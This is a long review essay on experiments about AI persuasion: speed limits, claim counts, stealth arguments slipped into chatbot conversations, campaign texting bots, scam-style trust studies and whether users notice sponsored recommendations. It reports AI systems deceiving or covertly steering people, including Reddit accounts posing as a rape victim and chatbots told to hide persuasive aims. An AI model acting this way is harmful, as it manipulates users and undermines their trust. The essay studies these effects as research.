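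During coaching, the debaters could talk to their AI opponent, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. They trailed the AI models in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it.

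The researchers also slowed the AI down and shortened its replies. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in 95 seconds. The slowed AI wrote 55 words in 92 seconds, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the same AI without limits.

The slowed AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the unrestricted AI's averaged 6.5, so longer conversations cannot explain the unrestricted AI's advantage. The coached debaters averaged only 4.7 turns, yet the slowed AI only matched them in persuasiveness.

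Human tiredness did not give AI its lead either. The canvassers averaged about 50 conversations each, and human persuaders often held several back to back, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no decline in their effectiveness over successive conversations. But these were short, paid conversations with different strangers, so they do not test the persuasion fatigue that builds up in repeated arguments with one person.

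### What the speed limit took away

The slowed AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Listeners rated both how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were about 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of how well the AI had understood them and how much they had enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate.

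Each extra claim seems to add less than the one before. At the 2025 rate of 0.3 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have reduced the effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. If the drop in claims caused the whole loss, the AI became about 2.6 points less persuasive each time the number of claims halved.

The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, though. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Each of the human persuaders' claims was apparently more effective, or they had some other strength that made up for making fewer.

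It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits the listener. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing them. This last possibility is the most worrying, because restating a single fact would then persuade people too.

The test also changed length and delay together. A short reply contains fewer claims, and a 92-second wait gives the listener time to think of objections, so either could have made the AI less persuasive. Separating the two effects would require giving some listeners 294 words after a long wait and others 55 words immediately. If the delay mattered most, a pause before each reply would protect listeners without withholding information.

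### The listener's attention budget

A human debater who spends 95 seconds on a 54-word message gives the listener about 13 seconds of reading, at 250 words a minute. That is about seven seconds of the debater's time for each second of the listener's. The AI writes 294 words in less than a second, and the listener needs about 71 seconds to read them. The argument for restraint starts from this difference in time.

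Over 6.5 turns, the AI's replies come to about 1,900 words, or seven and a half minutes of reading. The median conversation lasts 14 minutes, which leaves the person about six and a half minutes to think, type and check anything.

If checking a claim takes two minutes, enough for a quick search and a look at one source, checking all 37 claims would take 74 minutes, more than five times as long as the conversation. A listener who spent all of the remaining six and a half minutes checking would get through three.

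The slowed AI made 12 claims, which would take 24 minutes to check. The listener spent nearly ten minutes waiting for its replies and less than a minute and a half reading them. Someone who used the waiting time to check claims could get through almost five of the 12. The listener's capacity to check claims is the same in both cases, but the share of the argument it covers rises from about 8% to about 40%.

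These sums overstate the listener's difficulty in one respect, because nobody has to check every claim. If a fifth of the claims are false, a random sample of three has a roughly even chance of including at least one of them. Finding a false claim can make the listener warier of the chatbot's other claims. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a quiz in which each participant faced the same persuader for all ten questions. Participants who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards, in 60.5% of cases instead of 72.6%. There was no significant drop with human persuaders.

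A persistent persuader therefore gives the listener more chances to learn that it is unreliable. This protected those participants only partly, since they still followed Claude's advice more often than not. It also works only if the listener knows enough to spot the error.

The budget does not show that lack of time caused the persuasion. Participants had no particular reason to check what they read, and many might have checked nothing even with an extra hour. Long, fast replies may also have given them less opportunity to counterargue. But the figures do show that relying on users to check a whole conversation at this speed is not a realistic safeguard.

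### How opinions move from turn to turn

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation do not show when people changed their minds. If their opinions shifted steadily, a chatbot would persuade them more by continuing the conversation, but if most of the shift came with the first reply or two, continuing would add little.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their views again after each message from GPT-5, mostly in four-turn conversations. They sorted 84 people by how their ratings changed over the conversation. Of these, 44 barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then drifted part of the way back, ending about 44 points closer.

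On that evidence, the third and fourth replies persuaded people less than the first two, and may have undone some of the earlier persuasion. But the sample is small, and answering the same question after every message may encourage people to stick to an answer. Sorting people largely by how much their views changed will also tend to produce one group whose views changed little and another whose views changed a lot.

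Researchers often replace the listener with another AI model, which is cheaper and allows longer tests. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) ran six-turn debates in which a language model played listeners with invented personalities and the same model scored the persuader after each turn. Scores for the stronger persuaders kept rising, while the weaker ones levelled off sooner and sometimes repeated themselves. This suggests that staying power may help a model with enough new things to say, but the result may not apply to human listeners. In a check with five people and 50 conversations, the persuasion scores for human and simulated listeners had a correlation of only about 0.45.

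*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports that longer messages persuade better, but its listeners were AI models too.

Simulated listeners are particularly unsuitable for studying persistence. Moore and colleagues tested them with a persuader that only stated, in one sentence each turn, that the proposition was true or that it was false. Ordinary language models playing the listener changed their beliefs more in response to this than to GPT-5's real arguments. In one case, the simulated belief shifted by 89 points in response to the one-sentence persuader and by less than one point in response to GPT-5. A benchmark built on such listeners would favour a persuader that simply repeats itself. The researchers did not test the one-sentence persuader on people, so its effect on them is unknown.

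A chatbot that never tires may still change its position during a debate. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), people debated controversial topics with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, with the model assigned the opposite view. On a five-point scale, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.87 points, compared with 0.75 for people who only read a statement. The chatbot's rating changed more, by 1.19 points. The human figures count movement in either direction, so they may obscure some persuasion.

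Newer evidence suggests that models can argue without conceding. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which persuaders argued for assigned positions, some of them false. In one experiment, the AI conceded in none of 702 conversations, while human persuaders conceded in 39 of 614, often in their first message. Across the experiments, when the listener and the AI disagreed, the AI won 71% of the time if it did not concede and 8% if it did.

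That gap partly reflects which cases the AI conceded, since persuaders are more likely to give up when their case is bad and the listener is confident. Firmness can also explain little of AI's lead over people. Human persuaders conceded in 6.4% of conversations, so even if holding firm would have succeeded every time, their success rate would have risen by at most 6.4 percentage points.

### Donations and lasting effects

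AI was also better than humans at persuading people to donate small sums of money. In the last of the 2026 experiments, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to AI, and those who donated gave more. The conversations were short, with a median of five turns and ten minutes.

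Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The experiment did not include a slowed AI, so it is unclear whether speed explains the larger gifts. Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests caution, because conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their attitudes.

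Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, 2,782 listeners from the later experiments rated the political issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

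A persuader whose effects fade has a reason to come back, and a chatbot can do so easily. Staying power may therefore matter more between conversations than within them. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research. A second conversation might restore the lost effect or add to it, or the listener might find it tedious. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on this, with more than 30,000 turns from repeated sessions and measures of persuasion after each session.

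### An experiment that is still missing

No study described here varied how many times a persuader tries again after the listener refuses. In Hackenburg's experiments, listeners partly chose how many turns the conversation lasted. People who stayed for ten turns may have been more interested to begin with, so comparing them with people who left after two would not show the effect of the extra turns.

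The closest work measures how chatbots behave instead of how people respond. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes tests in which researchers wrote messages from a user with suicidal thoughts who keeps turning down the suggestion to seek help. In 698 of 2,550 conversations (27%), the chatbot was still making the suggestion after nine refusals and reached the limit of ten. Many people would want it to persist in that situation, but no real user received the suggestions, so the tests cannot show whether the ninth did more good than the first. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), real people heard from the same persuader over a long period, but it slipped its arguments into ordinary conversations and was not meant to answer refusals.

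A direct test of persistence would resemble the pharmacy example. Participants would come to a chatbot with an errand, and it would make one unrelated suggestion. If they refused, it would be randomly assigned to drop the subject or raise it again once, twice or four times. The total number of words would stay the same, so that more persistence did not also mean more information. Some participants would get a new argument each time, and others would get the same one. Some could also finish their errand without answering the suggestion.

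To distinguish persuasion from giving in, the researchers would record who agreed and separately ask people what they believed, both at the time and some weeks later.

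## How much persuasion happens in ordinary use

Almost all the listeners in the experiments described so far had agreed to discuss the persuader's subject. In ordinary life, a persuader has to start that conversation, and limited attention protects people. They ignore messages, close windows, and mostly use chatbots for other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and roughly one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

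Several researchers conclude that lack of exposure limits AI persuasion more than lack of skill does. A chatbot may win most of its arguments and still change few minds, because people seldom argue with it.

### Reaching people and persuading them

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person must receive a message and then accept it. In laboratory experiments, participants are certain to receive the message, and researchers measure whether they accept it.

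In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, conversations with two Claude models were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later.

Chen and colleagues then tried to find people who would talk to the chatbot outside a survey. They advertised on Meta's social networks and offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If 5% of those who talk change their minds, showing the advertisement to 100,000 people would produce about 880 conversations and 44 changed minds. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video advertisement would change 50 minds in an audience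 of that size. On these assumptions, the chatbot is a hundred times as effective as the video with each person it reaches, but so few people talk to it that it changes slightly fewer minds overall.

They also estimated the cost of persuading each voter. Video advertisements cost about five cents per view in the 2024 election, so at one changed mind per 2,000 views, each persuaded voter costs about $100. Recruiting someone to talk to the chatbot cost $3.68 with ordinary advertisements, $2.64 with the dollar offer and $2.39 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. At one changed mind per 20 conversations, that comes to $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter.

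These figures make chatbots look cheaper than they probably are. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's experimental effect would survive in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues applied the 1% to advertisements but did not reduce the chatbot's effect, an imbalance they acknowledge. Applying 14% to both would put the cost at about $7 for advertisements and between $340 and $530 for chatbots. Newer models persuade better, which would lower the chatbot figure, but the ranking depends on how much of each effect survives in real life, which nobody has measured.

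Scale was the firmer obstacle. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 changed minds if every one of them took part.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to persuade people without recruiting them, by having the chatbot slip arguments into conversations that users start for their own reasons. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and a phone version, emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and enrolled 4,423 of them. Participants first spent four weeks using the platform for paid tasks such as planning trips, so that they would be familiar with it before any persuasion began.

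The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In the stealth group (1,422 people), the chatbot argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when there was a natural opening. The control group (1,106) used the same chatbot without the instruction to persuade. The third group (632) also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

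Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance, because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant whenever someone mentions jobs, money or automation. They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. So, for all three groups, they added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics to the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had come across basic income at least once. Without the changes, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with them, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

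The main results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.034 would move someone from the 50th percentile of the control group to just past the 51st, and a shift of 0.36 would move them to the 64th.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
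| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the share taking the chatbot's side on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Words in the sentences naming basic income, per conversation (median) | 54 | 212 |

Velez and colleagues point out that one percentage point could decide a close election, although their estimate for that question is also compatible with no effect. They expect a smaller effect on subjects where people have already taken sides.

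### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Some of the chatbot's mentions of basic income did not clearly argue its assigned side, and only 44% of the stealth group had a conversation in which it did. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who received such an argument because of the instruction, assuming that the instruction affected no one else. Reaching everybody would therefore have roughly doubled the overall effect, but it would still have been only a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

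The remaining factor of five must come from the arguments or from the timing of the survey. People who received at least one argument for the assigned side received an average of 2.7 over eight weeks. At 54 words each, that is around 150 words about basic income, fewer than the overt chatbot wrote in one conversation. Many people also had weeks to forget the arguments, whereas the overt group answered immediately after its conversation. The stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so in the previous week. People chose when to talk about money, so these groups may differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with the effect of each mention fading quickly.

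The overt effect might have worn off too, but Velez and colleagues dropped a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the stealth effect was so small.

A pilot on the same platform suggests that a chatbot with an undisclosed aim can still persuade people when they spend a conversation on its subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which for some of them argued that social media is good for mental health without disclosing its instructions. Compared with a balanced chatbot, it shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The shift was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine.

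The experiment's weekly surveys show no sign that repetition increased the effect. Their estimates range from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none differs reliably from zero. But two-thirds of the stealth group had not encountered the subject by the fifth week, so little exposure had accumulated, and surveys with this much error could easily have missed an effect as small as the final one. Velez and colleagues also compared people whose earlier conversations suggested many openings with people whose conversations suggested few. The first group received an average of 1.87 short arguments and the second 0.78, and this difference of about one argument had no measurable effect.

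The experiment is therefore a good test of availability. The chatbot was available at all hours for two months to people who had grown used to it, yet it had few chances to persuade them and little success when it tried. The experiment tests repetition only under a strict limit, and it doesn't test what happens when a chatbot openly presses people. Nobody in the stealth group heard an argument again in the same conversation after saying no, because the instruction ruled that out.

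The researchers set the limit to avoid suspicion, and a company might follow it for the same reason. Some participants noticed the slant anyway, and the stealth group was slightly less willing than the control group to keep using the platform.

### Four arguments in four weeks

In *Talk2AI*, Italian adults argued openly with a chatbot in a ten-turn conversation every week for four weeks. The study assigned each person one of four models and one of three topics (climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation), and kept both the same throughout. The researchers told the models to point out fallacies in the user's opening argument, keep replies to about 100 words, and never let the user change the subject.

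That last instruction is a form of persistence. A chatbot that follows it for 40 turns over a month comes closer to a tireless persuader than anything in the stealth experiment. After each conversation, people rated from 1 to 100 how much it had changed their opinion and how well their original arguments had held up. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity related to the topic.

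*Talk2AI* publishes these records, so other researchers can check whether people report less change after a fourth conversation than after a first. But they can't isolate the effect of the persistence, because every model had the same instruction and the study describes no control group. People are also unreliable at reporting changes in their own opinions.

The attendance figures are more direct evidence of exposure. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and 770 of those passed the quality checks. The platform recorded 5,214 conversations, just under two per registered person. Most people who signed up for a month of arguing with a chatbot did not finish, although some conversations were missing because of lost connections and some people may never have started. Those who finished are probably more patient with chatbots than the average Italian, so any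 persuasion measured among them may overstate the effect of the same four conversations on everyone else.

### The sceptics' case

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) accepts the laboratory results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting someone's attention is hard, that changing a view they already hold is harder, and that both difficulties will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether its purpose is good or bad.

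In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost heavily. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, so there was no late swing toward the side that used AI most.

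This evidence is weaker than it looks, because polls miss for many reasons and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. More importantly for chatbots, an advertisement can't answer a viewer, so we can't infer anything about conversation from its failure.

NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes campaign chatbots that imitate a candidate's way of talking and text thousands of voters at once. In one campaign that Tadepalli describes, 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 exchanges of that length.

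Those numbers support the exposure argument, since more than 98% of voters avoided a conversation by not replying. The chatbot's stamina could still matter in the long exchanges. If each took an hour, a single canvasser would need one to two months of full-time work to hold them all, while the chatbot can hold them in the same afternoon. The true workload may be smaller because text conversations have gaps. There is also no figure for how many voters would have replied to a human volunteer. Persuasion was not always the purpose, either. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a West Virginia candidate who personally opposed much of AI but adopted the chatbots so that voters would feel heard.

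Tadepalli also points to covert campaigns on social media. OpenAI's first report on foreign operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none gained any real audience. Several had the chatbot write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli argues that experiments, by contrast, offer "easy-mode persuasion" because volunteers give their attention in advance and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source.

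In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) places AI somewhere between the ordinary person and the ordinary professional persuader. Linch gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments. This judgment covers persuasion in a very broad sense, including building relationships and founding movements, so it does not contradict Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI beats experts in short text conversations.

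### Persuasion that nobody would see

The absence of visible effects from AI persuasion is good evidence only if such effects would be visible. Successful operations are harder to recognise than failed ones, because a failed one may be a conspicuous network of accounts replying to itself. Linch describes a successful case, in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them. The accounts invented personal histories, including that of a rape victim, and ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The forum's users were asking for arguments, so the experiment, like a laboratory study, did not have to compete for their attention. But it happened in public, among people who had not signed up for a study, and an observer looking for signs of AI persuasion would have seen only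 some unusually persuasive users.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists further examples. State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and extremist groups have used it to recruit on a larger scale. AISI says these cases don't show how effective the influence was. Election results are a poor place to look for such influence, though, because fraud or recruitment can succeed by persuading only a few people.

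Velez and colleagues reply that persuasion by a major chatbot must appear in what it writes, so outsiders could catch it by regularly sending the same questions and watching for changes in the answers. This would work for a standing instruction that applies to everyone, but much less well for instructions that apply only to certain users, and not at all for a stranger's private messages.

The other reply to the sceptics is that many people seek out long conversations with chatbots. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening, or asks an assistant for advice on money and health, already gives it the attention that campaigns struggle to get. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), an AISI researcher reports studies in which people came to want more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. Chatbots that showed a moderate amount of relationship-seeking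 behaviour produced the strongest attachment. If that pattern holds generally, limited attention would protect people less, because they would keep talking after the conversation had stopped being worth their time. Some companion apps also try to persuade users to stay when they say goodbye.

Operators also have no trouble reaching people who need the chatbot for an errand. The man renewing his prescription did not choose to discuss smoking, and the pharmacy did not have to pay to reach him. Statistics on how rarely users raise politics don't show how often operators can reach people this way.

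### A week of messages from a stranger

Persistence should matter most in a relationship that lasts days or weeks. Romance scams depend on such a relationship, because the scammer builds emotional trust over a long text conversation before asking for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled study with harmless requests to test whether an AI could earn that kind of trust.

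Researchers told participants that they were studying how people form relationships online and that participants would text two people for seven days. One of the two was an AI. The human partners had six hours of training, and both partners followed a similar seven-day plan for building trust and kept all conversation platonic. Participants were to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and participants then completed questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. Afterwards the researchers told them about the AI.

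Participants trusted the AI more overall than the human partner (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. The AI's request succeeded with 46% of participants, compared with 18% for the human's.

Only 22 people completed the study, after 10 of the original 32 withdrew, citing time or lack of interest. Ten people agreed to the AI's request and four to the human's. On a standard test for paired answers, that gap is statistically significant only if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The requests also differed, with the human recommending a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app. The result for trust is better supported than the result for compliance.

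This study also created exposure by asking participants to contact both partners every day. Beyond that minimum, they could divide their attention as they liked, and they sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI. One participant called its company "almost addictive". The exposure argument holds that a persuader must get people's attention before persuading them, and in a relationship, a persuader who is pleasant to talk to can get more of it each day.

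Staying power is only one possible reason the AI earned more trust. Participants described it as positive and a very good listener, and a warm partner who wrote once a day might have earned as much trust. Testing this would require a second AI partner with the same manner but a limit on how often it could write. The human partners also weren't professional scammers. Gressel and colleagues note that these partners lacked months of practice and the desperation of people forced into the work, so the AI's lead over a real criminal operation may be smaller.

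Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations. All 34 people interviewed about AI from late 2024 onward said they used it daily, mainly to translate and polish messages. No interviewee described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models.

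## Whether people notice that a chatbot is persuading them

Fogg hoped that people who knew persuaders' tactics would recognise them and protect themselves. This knowledge helps chatbot users only if they recognise the tactics during the conversation, while they are also reading, thinking and typing. Since the 1990s, consumer psychologists have studied when people recognise such tactics, mostly those of salespeople. More recently, researchers have asked people who had just talked to a chatbot what they noticed.

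### How recognition changes a message

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, described how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with them. In their model, a listener draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge covers the product or issue under discussion. Agent knowledge covers the persuader, including their expertise and motives. Persuasion knowledge covers which tactics people use, why they work and how to respond.

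Suppose a woman asks an online bookshop's chatbot for a novel to read on a long flight, and it suggests two. It describes the first in 80 words, covering the plot twists and how well the book suits her taste for sea stories. It says only that the second is a solid read, although some readers find the middle slow. Her topic knowledge doesn't help, because she hasn't heard of either book. She knows from her agent knowledge that the shop sells both, so she sees no reason for it to prefer one. She takes the remark about the slow middle as candid advice.

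Then she learns that a publisher pays the shop to promote the first book. The text is the same, but the long description now looks like a sales pitch, and the remark about the slow middle looks like a way of putting her off the other book. She also notices that the chatbot mentioned no faults in the first book. She now treats the chatbot's remarks as information about the seller as well as the books, which Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning.

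Omissions can change meaning in the same way. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose page on the review site Yelp lacks a hygiene grade. Some readers will assume a glitch, but a reader who thinks about why a business might leave the grade out may suspect that the kitchen is dirty. Many participants in Enke's experiments failed to correct for selected evidence in this way.

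The woman might still buy the first book, and she might be right to, since it may suit her. Noticing that the chatbot is persuading her changes how much weight she gives the recommendation, but she still makes the decision.

### Too busy to be suspicious

People don't always use what they know about persuasion. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) proposed that whether they do depends on how easily a selling motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. In their experiments, a salesperson flattered a customer either before a purchase, when the motive was obvious, or after it, when the motive was less obvious. They compared people in the customer's position, who were busy with the exchange, with observers who had nothing else to do.

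When the salesperson's motive was obvious, both the busy customers and the observers used their persuasion knowledge to judge the salesperson. When it was less obvious, the busy customers were less likely to do so, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did.

Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* explains the result as a two-step judgement. A first impression ("she seems nice") forms automatically, and correcting it ("but she earns commission") takes effort that a busy person may not be able to spare. Reminding busy customers of persuasion motives beforehand, in a context unrelated to the sale, made them more suspicious, but reminding them of persuasion tactics in general did not.

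Someone reading a chatbot's long replies and writing answers is like the busy customer. If people need spare mental capacity to become suspicious, long replies leave them less of it, whether or not the operator intends this. But a chatbot's user is under less pressure than a customer facing a clerk, because nobody is waiting for an answer and the user can reread the last reply. Researchers could measure how much taking part affects suspicion by showing transcripts of persuasive chats to people who were not in them and comparing their suspicions with those of the participants.

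Campbell and Kirmani measured how suspicious people were, but not whether the suspicion was justified. A clerk who compliments a shopper after the sale has less to gain, so the observers may have been the ones who misjudged. In a field experiment reported in *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004), real shoppers made this mistake too, reacting badly to flattery whether it came before or after they bought something. They responded only slightly better when the clerk had first given a negative opinion. UBC News describes experiments of this type at a campus sunglasses kiosk, where clerks told students "I think they look good on you" before or after they paid.

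Main's shoppers were suspicious even while taking part in a sale, which suggests that people can react to a familiar warning sign without much thought. Most people have learned to distrust a compliment from a sales clerk. They have had less time to learn to recognize a chatbot's sales pitch, and a paragraph of facts with a mild criticism of the alternative doesn't resemble a compliment.

### Knowing that it is an AI

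Friestad and Wright's model should apply to AI, since nothing in it requires the persuader to be human, but people's agent knowledge may differ. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which everyone read the same argument against their own view on a policy. Some participants believed a person had written it, and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it came from AI were more open to it, more willing to share it and look for more information, and less hostile toward the opposing side.

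The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading than a human opponent. If so, when the persuader is a chatbot, busy people have more trouble thinking of the motive they need to have in mind. A user may correctly believe that a program has no interest in selling anything but overlook the company that wrote its instructions.

Telling people that AI wrote a message does not necessarily change how much it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly labelled the message as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave it no label. The messages moved views by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants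 who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far views moved.

That result has limits, partly because the label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust of machines. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* notes that the data date from 2024, and that the messages were deliberately factual and logical, so they may have been unusually resistant to scepticism about AI. Attitudes to AI may have changed in the two years since. Still, both lines of research indicate that a label alone provides little protection, and Lu's experiments suggest that it may lower people's guard.

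Labels also matter more if chatbots have to slow down. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and message length, listeners rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. A rule that made chatbots less persuasive by slowing them would therefore also make them harder to recognise as machines.

### Knowing that it has an aim

Users can know that they are talking to an AI without knowing that its operator wants something from them. In their experiment on universal basic income, Velez and colleagues measured whether participants noticed such a motive. At the end of the eight weeks, participants rated how much they agreed that the platform had felt biased and that it had been trying to persuade them. People who had just had the overt conversation, or a neutral one, rated that conversation on the same two statements.

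| Increase compared with a chatbot that was not persuading (standard deviations) | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| "Trying to persuade me" | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| "Felt biased" | 0.12 | 1.28 |

Each stealth figure is a rise of just over a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. But participants were rating everything the platform had written over eight weeks, and fewer than half of the stealth group had received any argument for the assigned side. If only those people became more suspicious, their "trying to persuade" rating rose by about 0.25 standard deviations, which is still only a sixth of the overt figure. The arguments were one or two sentences in a couple of conversations, so it is perhaps surprising that they affected the ratings at all.

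These averages cannot show how many participants noticed, or whether they knew which subject the chatbot was slanting. The consent form also mentioned that participants might see persuasive information, so they may all have been more alert than ordinary users.

The stealth treatment was about a twelfth as noticeable as the overt conversation, but also only about a tenth as persuasive. That is reassuring about politics, where a chatbot has to bring up a subject the user did not ask about. Shopping is different, because the user asks for a recommendation and the chatbot can favour a product without changing the subject.

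Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books that the search engine or chatbot showed them were "sponsored". Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who had noticed nothing.

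| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

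Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did when it was told to hide its aim. The scores in the table imply that about one person in ten reported bias even when the shop had only changed the order of the books, so the hidden persuasion raised that share by only a few percentage points.

People who did notice something usually identified it correctly. Of the products they named, 80.1% were sponsored in the persuading condition and 68.0% in the hidden condition. People had more trouble becoming suspicious in the first place, as Campbell and Kirmani's account would predict for busy people who see no obvious motive.

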